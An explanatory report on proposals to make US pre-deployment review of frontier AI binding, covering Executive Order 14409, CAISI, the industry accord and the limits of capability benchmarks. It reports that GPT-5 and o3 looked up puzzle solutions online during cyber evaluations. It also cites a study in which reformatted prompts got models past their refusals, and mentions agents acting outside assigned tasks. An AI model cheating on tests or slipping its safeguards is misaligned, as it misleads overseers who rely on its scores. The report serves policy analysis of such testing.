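# Could the U.S. government make AI pre-deployment review binding when model capabilities are hard to measure?

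## What pre-deployment review is and how the United States came to a voluntary one

In pre-deployment review, a government, or someone acting for it, examines an artificial intelligence model before its developer releases it. Such review is voluntary in the United States, so a developer that declines to take part breaks no law. President Donald Trump set up the current arrangement on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, under which federal agencies can examine the most capable models for their ability to attack computer systems. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would make review binding by requiring developers to undergo it.

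The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data without specifying in advance what they will be able to do. They find out by testing, which is why testing is so important in this debate.

Testers usually measure a model's capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark for hacking might consist of 100 programs, each with a security flaw, and the score might be the number the model breaks into. A threshold is the score at which a legal consequence begins, say 60 out of 100. The score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. Suppose the model breaks into 45 programs when it gets one attempt and no tools, and into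 70 when testers give it specialist software, more computing power and ten attempts. (The numbers are invented.) Both results are valid, but only the second reaches the threshold.

Developers use safeguards, which are refusals, filters and monitoring, to limit what users can get out of a model that has a dangerous ability. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Testers can measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, or how much work it takes to get past them when they are on. A model can look alarming on the first measure and acceptable on the second.

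### Access, testing and permission

Talk of "government review" runs together three arrangements that a lawmaker could adopt separately.

Access means that officials can use the model before other people can. Testing means that someone runs evaluations on it. The two often go together, but a private auditor can test a model that no official has used, and an agency with early access might use the model to patch its own networks rather than evaluate it. Permission means that the developer may not release the model until the government agrees. New medicines already require such permission, and for AI it would amount to pre-approval, the strongest form of binding review.

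A statute could require developers to give the government access to a model for testing, but leave them free to release it on schedule whatever the tests showed. Such a review would be binding but carry no veto, making it a much smaller step than licensing. Each American arrangement since 2023 is easier to understand if one asks whether it included access, testing, or a veto.

### From a reporting duty to testing agreements

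The first federal arrangement was compulsory, though narrow. Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their own safety tests to the government. The requirement rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defense (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). It did not give officials the model itself or a say over its release. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

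Voluntary testing had meanwhile started separately. In 2023 the Biden administration created an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and in 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it their major new models before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out two weaknesses in those agreements, which made no provision for telling the public about the tests and left out other frontier developers.

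In June 2025, under the new administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a move away from regulation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the center still does much the same core work, evaluating what frontier models could contribute to cyberattacks and to biological or chemical weapons. No statute establishes the center, so a later administration could easily close it.

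A single model changed the White House's attitude. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could, on its own, exploit vulnerabilities in major operating systems and applications. The company held back a general release and shared the model with 50 organizations, which used it to find and repair flaws in their software. *US to evaluate upcoming models* recounts that the White House objected when Anthropic proposed to add another 70. It cited national security and also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and the additional organizations. The administration was thus already trying to influence who could use an unreleased model, although it had no review procedure and nobody had specified its legal authority.

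Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), published on May 4, described a plan to require the Pentagon to safety-test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Other outlets reported the same day that the White House was considering a mandatory review by executive order. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give CAISI access to their models before release, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first to beat China.

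The department also said that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, so government testing of frontier models has been routine for some time. The total is weaker evidence of review before release, because it includes models already on the market as well as unreleased ones, and the department did not say whether any result had changed or delayed a release. The five agreements also left out at least one large developer, Meta.

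That same May, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, described a process in which developers would release a model only after it had been shown to be safe, "just like an FDA drug." This implied that developers would need permission, whereas the CAISI agreements provided only for access and testing. Within a few days, the administration had put forward two quite different ideas of review. The executive order then being drafted fell somewhere between them. According to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* (2026), an earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Trump thought that draft too burdensome, called off a planned signing, and shortly afterwards signed a version with 30 days.

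### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is mostly about defending government networks and prosecuting computer crime. Section 3 covers model review and takes up little more than a page in the Federal Register.

Under Section 3(a), the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The NSA Director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. It is slightly unclear whether that phrase means setting the threshold or deciding which models have crossed it, but in practice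 the Director presumably does both.

Only hacking ability counts toward the designation. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers would fall outside the order. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate," so a company isn't guaranteed to learn how its model scored or how close it came to being designated. CAISI, the body with the record of evaluations, is involved only through the NIST Director, whose department the lead agencies must consult.

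Section 3(b) describes a three-part "voluntary framework" for access to models. First, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model. Second, it can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property. Third, the developer and the government together choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen critical infrastructure such as power grids and banks.

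The order's 30-day access period runs up to the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners," which comes before public release. The Congressional Research Service describes this correctly, but other accounts have been less accurate. The summary line of Cameron (2026), *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, says the government will assess models for up to 30 days "before they are released," and TechTarget used similar words. Forlini (2026), *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes up to 30 days to submit a model before its public release, which also mistakes the access period for a filing deadline.

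Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and utilities on September 1 and to everyone else on November 1. Under the order, the government's window can open on August 2. On the common press reading, it would open on October 2, a month after the banks and utilities got the model. The order gives access to the government first and selected defenders second, so that both have a head start over attackers. It doesn't limit how long the stage with trusted partners may last, or say what happens when a developer skips that stage and releases directly to the public.

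The 30-day cap applies only to access to models that are already covered, and a model must be tested first to find out whether it is covered. Section 3 sets no deadline for the government to decide that or to agree on the list of partners, so a developer who wanted to cooperate fully could wait much longer than a month.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. An agency therefore cannot cite the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but section 3(c) does not forbid a scheme with another legal basis. Section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing statutory authority, and Congress remains free to legislate. The disclaimer in section 3(c) names only permission requirements, so access and testing are optional because of the word "voluntary" in section 3(b) instead.

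Developers cannot enforce the order's 30-day cap in court, because under section 5 the order creates no enforceable rights against the government. If the NSA kept a company's model for 45 days, the company might have a claim under a contract or a statute, but not under the order.

### How voluntary the review is in practice

The Congressional Research Service notes that under a voluntary design, major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Participation has not been the visible problem. Forlini reports that OpenAI worked closely with the government ahead of the July 9 release of GPT-5.6, and that Google said on July 21 that it had supplied its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both reviews took place before the framework was complete.

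Companies have reasons to cooperate that the order does not mention. Tyler Saltsman, who runs the AI security firm EdgeRunner AI, told TechTarget that voluntary steps often turn into market expectations, especially for firms that sell to government agencies. Developers weighing an invitation from the NSA will also know that in June the administration had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market temporarily. Review is still not legally binding, because no rule specifies what a company must do or what happens if it refuses. But these pressures make participation so far weak evidence of how companies would behave if they felt free to refuse.

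### The unpublished framework and the White House accord

The agencies' 60 days ended on August 1. Two days later a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline" but did not describe its contents, Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also reported the confirmation. On August 4 the White House went over the document with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini, who reported on that meeting, was less sure that the text was final.

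The administration has no plans to publish the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said only participating companies will see the details. The order requires secrecy for the benchmarking process but not for the framework, so the White House chose to withhold the rules on access and confidentiality. Secrecy is defensible for test questions, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass them, but that reason does not apply to the procedure. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to secret, voluntary rules for such an important technology. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, so outsiders cannot check where the threshold lies or how many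 models have crossed it.

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Each company promised four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of its models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator
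- a committee of the board that oversees the rest

Under the accord, companies commit to testing by people they choose. Its four layers give the government neither access to a model nor a say over its release. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it names no common auditor and no single testing method. Trump called it "morally binding," but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) found no formal enforcement mechanism in it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord as saying that, as technology evolves, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." But those steps are internal controls and audits, and writing them into law would not create a government review.

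### October to early December 2026

Review remained voluntary through the autumn. On November 17, a week after two House members had introduced a bill to mandate it, MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* still described the June arrangement as voluntary. A second executive order of September 29, numbered 14434, directed agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," but it imposes no obligations on companies, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains. On October 16, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for handling AI agents that act outside their assigned tasks during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these practices as voluntary.

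CAISI adopted the new vocabulary in its name, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its position has weakened. In November, América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report in Spanish, cited two former officials who said the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Members of Congress had been asking since August why it had stopped publishing its findings on models. Critics quoted in the report feared political interference, while others thought being closer to the president might bring the center more money.

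The accord also gained deadlines. Administration officials met the signatories on December 3, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The companies face no penalty for missing these targets.

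Any change of policy from the White House may start with the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on October 4 under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, one of the group's vice chairs, said that the government would not simply take companies' word for their safety work. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group's charter includes considering whether AI laboratories should be legally required to notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents. That requirement would apply after something had gone wrong, which would make it closer to Biden's 2023 order than to a review before release. The group has 120 days to report to the president, so its recommendations are due in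 early 2027.

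## The argument that capabilities are too hard to measure for mandatory approval

Opponents of mandatory approval often begin by arguing that nobody can yet measure well enough what a frontier model can do. A government that refuses to approve a model has to give a reason, and an unreliable test result is a poor one. The steps of the argument are as follows.

1. To approve some models and refuse others, the government needs a criterion.
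2. The criterion needs a measure of capability that is valid (it tracks the ability in question) and repeatable (competent testers get the same result twice). It also needs a way to get from that capability to the risk of real harm.
3. No such measure exists for frontier models.
4. Mandatory approval would therefore be arbitrary, because officials would refuse models without a sound basis, or empty, because they would wave everything through.

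The argument applies mainly to laws that require government approval before a model is released. A law that only required developers to submit models for testing would largely avoid the problem, because officials can learn from an imperfect test without using it to block a release. Such a law would still need a way to choose which models to test, but a wrong choice would burden a developer for some weeks rather than keep its product off the market.

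### Who makes the argument, and on what grounds

Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy advisor at New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, states this argument most clearly, although she favors a mandate. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead* (Just Security, 2026), published three days after the president signed Executive Order 14409, she concedes that the popular comparison with drug approval is imperfect. Scientists can test a compound with a known formula, whereas a model behaves differently after further training, under malicious prompts, or when someone connects it to other systems. Many of the possible harms are still unknown, and experts in some fields dispute the tests. She writes that this difficulty makes mandatory pre-approval "seem unworkable."

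In the second half of her article, Olaizola Rosenblat accepts that many kinds of harm are hard to measure, but she makes an exception for hacking and wants mandatory review for it. She thinks whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw is a fairly objective question, because testers can check that the flaw exists and that the model exploited it. She considers this far less contested than whether a model could help build a bioweapon or encourage self-harm. In her view, the president "quietly solves" the measurement problem for hacking by ordering a government benchmark, and what remains is a political choice about whether to make review compulsory.

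In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, raises a more basic objection than the quality of current tests. He relies on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which economists trace to Frank Knight. A risk is a danger whose probability one can estimate. Under uncertainty, one can't estimate the probability and may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. Lyons classes drugs under risk because their chemistry is fixed, and language models under uncertainty because their billions of parameters interact with a nearly endless range of inputs and uses. He takes the distinction from his colleague Bronwyn Howell, who argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) that regulation based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen.

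According to AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024), a regulator can manage a harm only if it can define the harm, detect it, and design an instrument to prevent or reduce it. The instrument must also work, produce few false alarms and misses, and cost less than the damage it averts. AEI argues that regulators cannot meet the first condition for general-purpose models, because people use them for so many purposes that no one can define all the harms in advance.

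Lyons's own example is hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently. Developers with full access to their models have not eliminated it, so he doubts that a government program could certify a model as "safe" and fears that trying would create a false sense of security. The example supports his argument less than it seems to, because hallucination concerns how often a model goes wrong in ordinary use. A review aimed at hacking would test whether the model can do a particular thing at all, a narrower question that a single success can settle.

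The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank critical of heavy AI regulation, often appears on the same side, but measurement plays a small part in its case. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Castro argues that models resemble speech and publishing more than pharmaceuticals, that federal reviews are slow (he gives five to nine years for the safety review of a new aircraft), that requiring permission invites political interference, and that foreign developers would carry on regardless. He would presumably hold these objections even if capabilities could be measured perfectly. He also asks Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate frontier models, which only makes sense if evaluations give officials useful information.

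A more technical version of this argument comes from computer science. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) compare AI benchmarks with crash tests. Engineers know that a car that withstands a collision at 100 km/h will withstand one at any lower speed, because they have a physical theory of crashes. No comparable theory covers language models, so a good score under test conditions does not guarantee good performance under other conditions. Stanovsky and colleagues think this will remain true until major breakthroughs in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

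They back the claim with an experiment. They took 160 harmful requests from AIRBench, a benchmark that counts a model as safe when it refuses, and wrote each in 20 ways, changing only the formatting or the wording around the harmful content. They gave these prompts to 11 models and had another model grade the 35,200 answers. For most models the safety score moved by at least 5% between versions, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20%. In some cases, changing a prompt from lower to upper case was enough to make a model give instructions it had otherwise refused to give.

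This is good evidence that testing one phrasing of a question is not enough, but much weaker evidence against testing for dangerous capability. The experiment measured refusals, which are safeguards, and a model that gives smuggling advice in one format still has that knowledge when it refuses in another. The models were also small, between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may not carry over to frontier systems. The crash-test comparison is also a weaker objection when a test finds a dangerous capability. Regulators would need the kind of theory that Stanovsky and colleagues find missing to conclude from a pass that a model will behave well everywhere, but not to conclude that a model can break into computers after it does so in a test.

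Their alternative is to regulate AI by use, with mandatory human oversight in areas such as medical diagnosis and legal decisions, and warnings to users elsewhere. This approach suits some dangers better than others, because a hospital can comply with an oversight rule but someone using a model to attack a power grid is unlikely to.

### How measurements have failed

Whether capabilities can be measured matters because lawmakers already rely on benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes that the European Union's AI Act incorporates them in several provisions. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) describes a mismatch between the Act's demand for broad assessments of risk and existing tests, which mostly measure performance on tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that rules have an unreliable foundation when they rest on benchmarks that are saturated (the best models score too high for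 the benchmark to separate them) or contaminated (a model met the test questions during training). Several recent cases show different ways that benchmarks can fail.

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI built it in 2024 from an older, flawed set, with three experts reviewing each problem. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the slow progress was due to the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found material flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions for lacking a detail, such as a particular function name,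 that the problem never mentioned.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 often failed, and amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If those were impossible, a flawless programmer would score about 84%, and much of the apparent slowdown near 81% would be due to faulty tests. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Contamination seems to explain this, since every frontier model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem details. Because faulty tests lowered scores while leaked answers raised them, nobody could infer a model's ability from its total score.

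OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. Scores on the benchmark's public portion had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A statute that named either benchmark would have needed amending almost at once. But OpenAI did find the flaws, and it reports that such flaws are getting easier to find because models can now help inspect the tasks. Both benchmarks drew on public software projects, which a government test would not have to do.

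Writing original questions does not remove the problem. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a June update that addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch's finding that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar.

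The stable ranking is enough for a researcher comparing models, but a regulator with a fixed threshold needs the scores themselves to be accurate. If the threshold were 60%, a model that scored 58% could become subject to review just because someone corrected the answer key. The errors in this case made models look weaker than they were, which is more worrying for a safety review than making them look stronger.

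A sound benchmark can still give very different results for the same model. ARC-AGI-3 places a model in unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages its memory between steps, and 99.9% with another. The standard harness, which produced the lower score, let Astra carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The other preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

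Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to none, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points higher than its score in the standard harness at maximum effort. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. That summer, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed Sol's low scores to the standard harness retaining too little of the model's reasoning.

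Both of Astra's scores are valid, and another tester could presumably reproduce them, but each describes the model's performance only with a particular harness. A rule could require testers to use the best harness available, which is sensible if the worry is a well-equipped attacker, but they still wouldn't know whether someone will build a better one next month. A low score may therefore reflect only how hard the testers tried, even though a high score does prove ability.

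Scoring choices can be just as big a problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's "time horizon," which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the results. Sol would exceed a legal threshold of 10 hours under any of these scoring methods, but whether it exceeded a threshold of 40 hours would depend on the method. Lawmakers can choose a method in advance, as they do with many other conventions, but they would need a reason to prefer one, and the range of estimates suggests that specialists haven't yet agreed on one.

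The remaining gap is between what a model knows and what people can do with it. Hong and colleagues ran a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory biology. Only 5.2% of those with language models completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. A model that does well on written questions about laboratory technique may be little help to a beginner in the lab, so a regulator who treated a biology benchmark as a direct measure of danger could be badly wrong.

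The trial does not show that models are harmless in biology. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the participants were novices, so the result can't be extended to trained scientists. The models dated from mid-2025, several generations behind those a reviewer would assess now. The trial does show that researchers can measure models' effect on people directly, but recruiting volunteers and running weeks of laboratory work would be hard to fit into a 30-day review.

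These cases make it plausible that capabilities are too hard to measure for a test meant to certify a model as safe. They are a weaker objection to a test for a specific ability, because most of the errors I have described would lead testers to underrate a model. Contamination is the main exception, but it matters less when the task is to break into a system whose flaws nobody has published.

### Whether the conclusion follows

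Even if AI capabilities are hard to measure, that would rule out mandatory approval only if the law could not act on poor measurements, and in other fields it often does. Every state sets a blood-alcohol limit for drivers, although two people with the same reading can differ a good deal in how well they drive. Regulators approve drugs after trials on a limited number of patients and sometimes learn of rare side effects years later. Courts have often deferred to agencies on unsettled scientific questions.

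Opponents can answer that these rules rest on a record of harm. Decades of accidents link alcohol to crashes, so the limit is a crude measure of a known risk, but no similar record links benchmark scores to damage from AI. This is the distinction Lyons draws, and scholars of drug regulation give it some support. Carpenter and Ezell, at Harvard, examined approval regulation, in which a government license depends at least partly on required experiments. They found several reasons it might fit frontier AI poorly if "simplistically applied," including Knightian uncertainty and the difficulty of defining the product, though their qualifier leaves room for an adapted version. Castro thinks the bar for requiring approval should be higher for AI than for cars or drugs anyway, because he regards a model as closer to a publication.

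A legislature could also decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. Drug companies must make the case for their products, and Kevin Hassett implied the same for AI when he talked about releasing models only once they were shown to be safe. If the burden is on the developer, an inconclusive test means no release, which gives developers a reason to pay for better tests. This may be harsh, but it isn't arbitrary, because every developer faces the same rule. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that companies have a strong motive to comply when they can't enter the market otherwise, whereas large technology firms can budget for fines.

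Lyons's remarks on hallucination imply that if developers cannot predict their own models' failures, they cannot prove safety either, and a requirement that nobody can meet amounts to a ban. In practice officials would grant exceptions, which would justify Castro's fear of political favoritism. Lyons also expects the cost of compliance to protect incumbents from startups. He recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. In June 2026 the company called for mandatory pre-release testing by CAISI, which The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* likewise described as a mixture of real safety concern and business interest.

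This answer seems right about a duty to prove a model "safe." It is less convincing about a narrower duty, such as showing that specified tests, run with a specified budget and tools, found no ability above a stated threshold. A developer can meet that duty. But the result is only as informative as the tests, so shifting the burden of proof, which decides who loses when the evidence is inconclusive, cannot replace a decent measure of capabilities.

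If nobody can say what a model will do, nobody can say that releasing it is safe either, and the developer's decision to release it rests on the same weak tests as an official's decision to stop it. For cases of true uncertainty, AEI's own 2024 analysis recommends weighing the worst case of releasing a technology, which may be catastrophe, against the worst case of withholding it, including the forgone benefits. Under that approach, intervention is justified when "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. Officials would have to judge when that point has been reached, but they could refuse release on this ground without a measured probability of harm.

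Opponents reply that it is usually better to wait and learn. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) recommends rules for specific applications over general ones. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and would rely on insurance and redress. Lyons expects lawsuits to reveal which capabilities and design choices cause injury. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford lend this view some support in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They argue that many risks may appear only after deployment, which limits what earlier tests can find, and propose a reporting system for harmful incidents, similar to those used in health care and transportation.

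Learning from incidents works well when harms are frequent and individually small, but badly if the first incident is a successful attack on a power grid. Castro makes the other reply, that a U.S. refusal to approve a model achieves little when comparable models are available from abroad. The strength of that argument depends on how far foreign models trail American ones. The Decoder describes Chinese open models as not far behind, so a refusal might give defenders some months to patch their systems and little more.

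Lyons's treatment of Claude Mythos Preview is also in tension with his argument about measurement. He presents the case as self-policing at its best, because Anthropic found the danger through in-house testing and held the model back. If so, tests can already detect at least one danger well enough to justify delaying a release. Lyons could reply that a company knows its own model better than any agency does and can reverse its decision more easily. Both points may be correct, but they concern who should decide and don't depend on capabilities being hard to measure.

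### How much the cybersecurity exception settles

Olaizola Rosenblat's exception gives supporters their best answer to the argument, because a mandate limited to hacking would not require measuring bioweapon risk or self-harm. But her claim that the order has solved the problem was premature. When she wrote, the government benchmark did not exist, and the order had only told agencies to develop it. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who welcomed the voluntary process, told Fortune (2026) he was concerned that the order was vague about how the government would decide.

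An exploit either works or fails, so individual attempts are easier to score than advice about biology. But someone must still choose the targets, the harness, the number of attempts and the passing mark. Those choices changed Astra's score by 37 points and Sol's time horizon by a factor of 20.

Outsiders cannot examine the government's test. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* acknowledges that without secrecy, adversaries could work out which exploits the government can detect. But secrecy also prevents the kind of scrutiny that exposed the faults in SWE-bench and FrontierMath. Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. She proposes that federally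 funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT Lincoln Laboratory serve as independent assessors, while federal agencies keep the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess.

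## Whether cybersecurity tests measure capability well enough

In Just Security, Olaizola Rosenblat argues for a mandate limited to hacking, and her argument depends on exploits being easy to score. Single attempts largely are, but a reviewer wants to know what an attacker could do with the model against systems that matter. Testers have to infer that from attempts on particular targets under particular conditions, and some kinds of test support that inference better than others.

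### From staged puzzles to simulated networks

The simplest test in common use is the capture-the-flag challenge, a type of puzzle borrowed from hacking competitions. Its designer builds a small system with a deliberate weakness and hides a string of characters, the "flag," behind it. A model passes if it submits the right string, so grading requires no judgment. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British counterpart of CAISI, sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025.

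A correct flag shows that the model got the answer, but not how. CAISI searched the transcripts of its runs on Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles, and found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up the solution online in three cases and o3 in one. Testers therefore have to read transcripts before they count a success. UK AISI does this for its published results, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Puzzles also test one skill at a time, and their designers guarantee that there is a weakness to find.

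Other tests use real software with flaws that are already public. The tester takes a vulnerable version of a program, gives the model a description of the flaw, and sees whether the model can exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compares about fifteen cyber benchmarks, and those of this type differ a good deal in what they count as success:

- CyberGym has 1,507 past vulnerabilities. A model passes if it crashes the vulnerable version of the program but not the repaired one.
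- ExploitGym has 898. A model passes only if it gets the target to run code of the model's choosing, the most serious outcome, and another AI model judges whether it used the intended flaw.
- ExploitBench has 41, all in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. A model earns partial credit on a 16-step ladder that leads up to running its own code.

Whether an exploit "works" depends on what the tester wanted it to do. A model that could use a flaw to crash a program but not to take control of it would pass under CyberGym's rule and fail under ExploitGym's. Testers can check either outcome objectively, but someone has to decide which one matters.

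The highest achievable score is also not always clear. ExploitGym's developers told Epoch that only 60–70% of their vulnerabilities allow a model to run its own code, so Epoch treats 65% as a perfect score. Epoch also found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions are too vague to identify the flaw.

These tests don't measure discovery, because the tester supplies the flaw. As of June 2026, Epoch knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code. Counting discoveries in real software is a poor substitute. After Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable companies and projects was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, so the increase may be due as much to more searching as to the model's skill. In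 curl, a heavily audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Nobody can calculate what share of a program's flaws a model found, because the number that remain is unknown.

Irregular, a testing company that works with OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments, released a benchmark in late June that tries to measure how well AI models discover flaws. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the targets are real phones, databases, browsers and other systems with their normal defenses, and that Irregular plants no flaws and gives no hints about where to look. Irregular sets the goal (reading the contacts on a phone, for instance), the model's starting position and its computing budget, and the model chooses its own method. The model proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden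 value that it can reach only by achieving the goal. A failure is harder to interpret, because the target may contain no exploitable flaw.

A cyber range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 linked steps, from initial exploration to full takeover, which UK AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Testers record how many attempts end in a takeover and how far the others got. The range is more realistic than a puzzle because it is longer and the model has to connect one step to the next. But its builders planted the flaws and a path through them, which makes it less realistic than Irregular's benchmark in that respect.

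### What successes and failures show

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, finishing it in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

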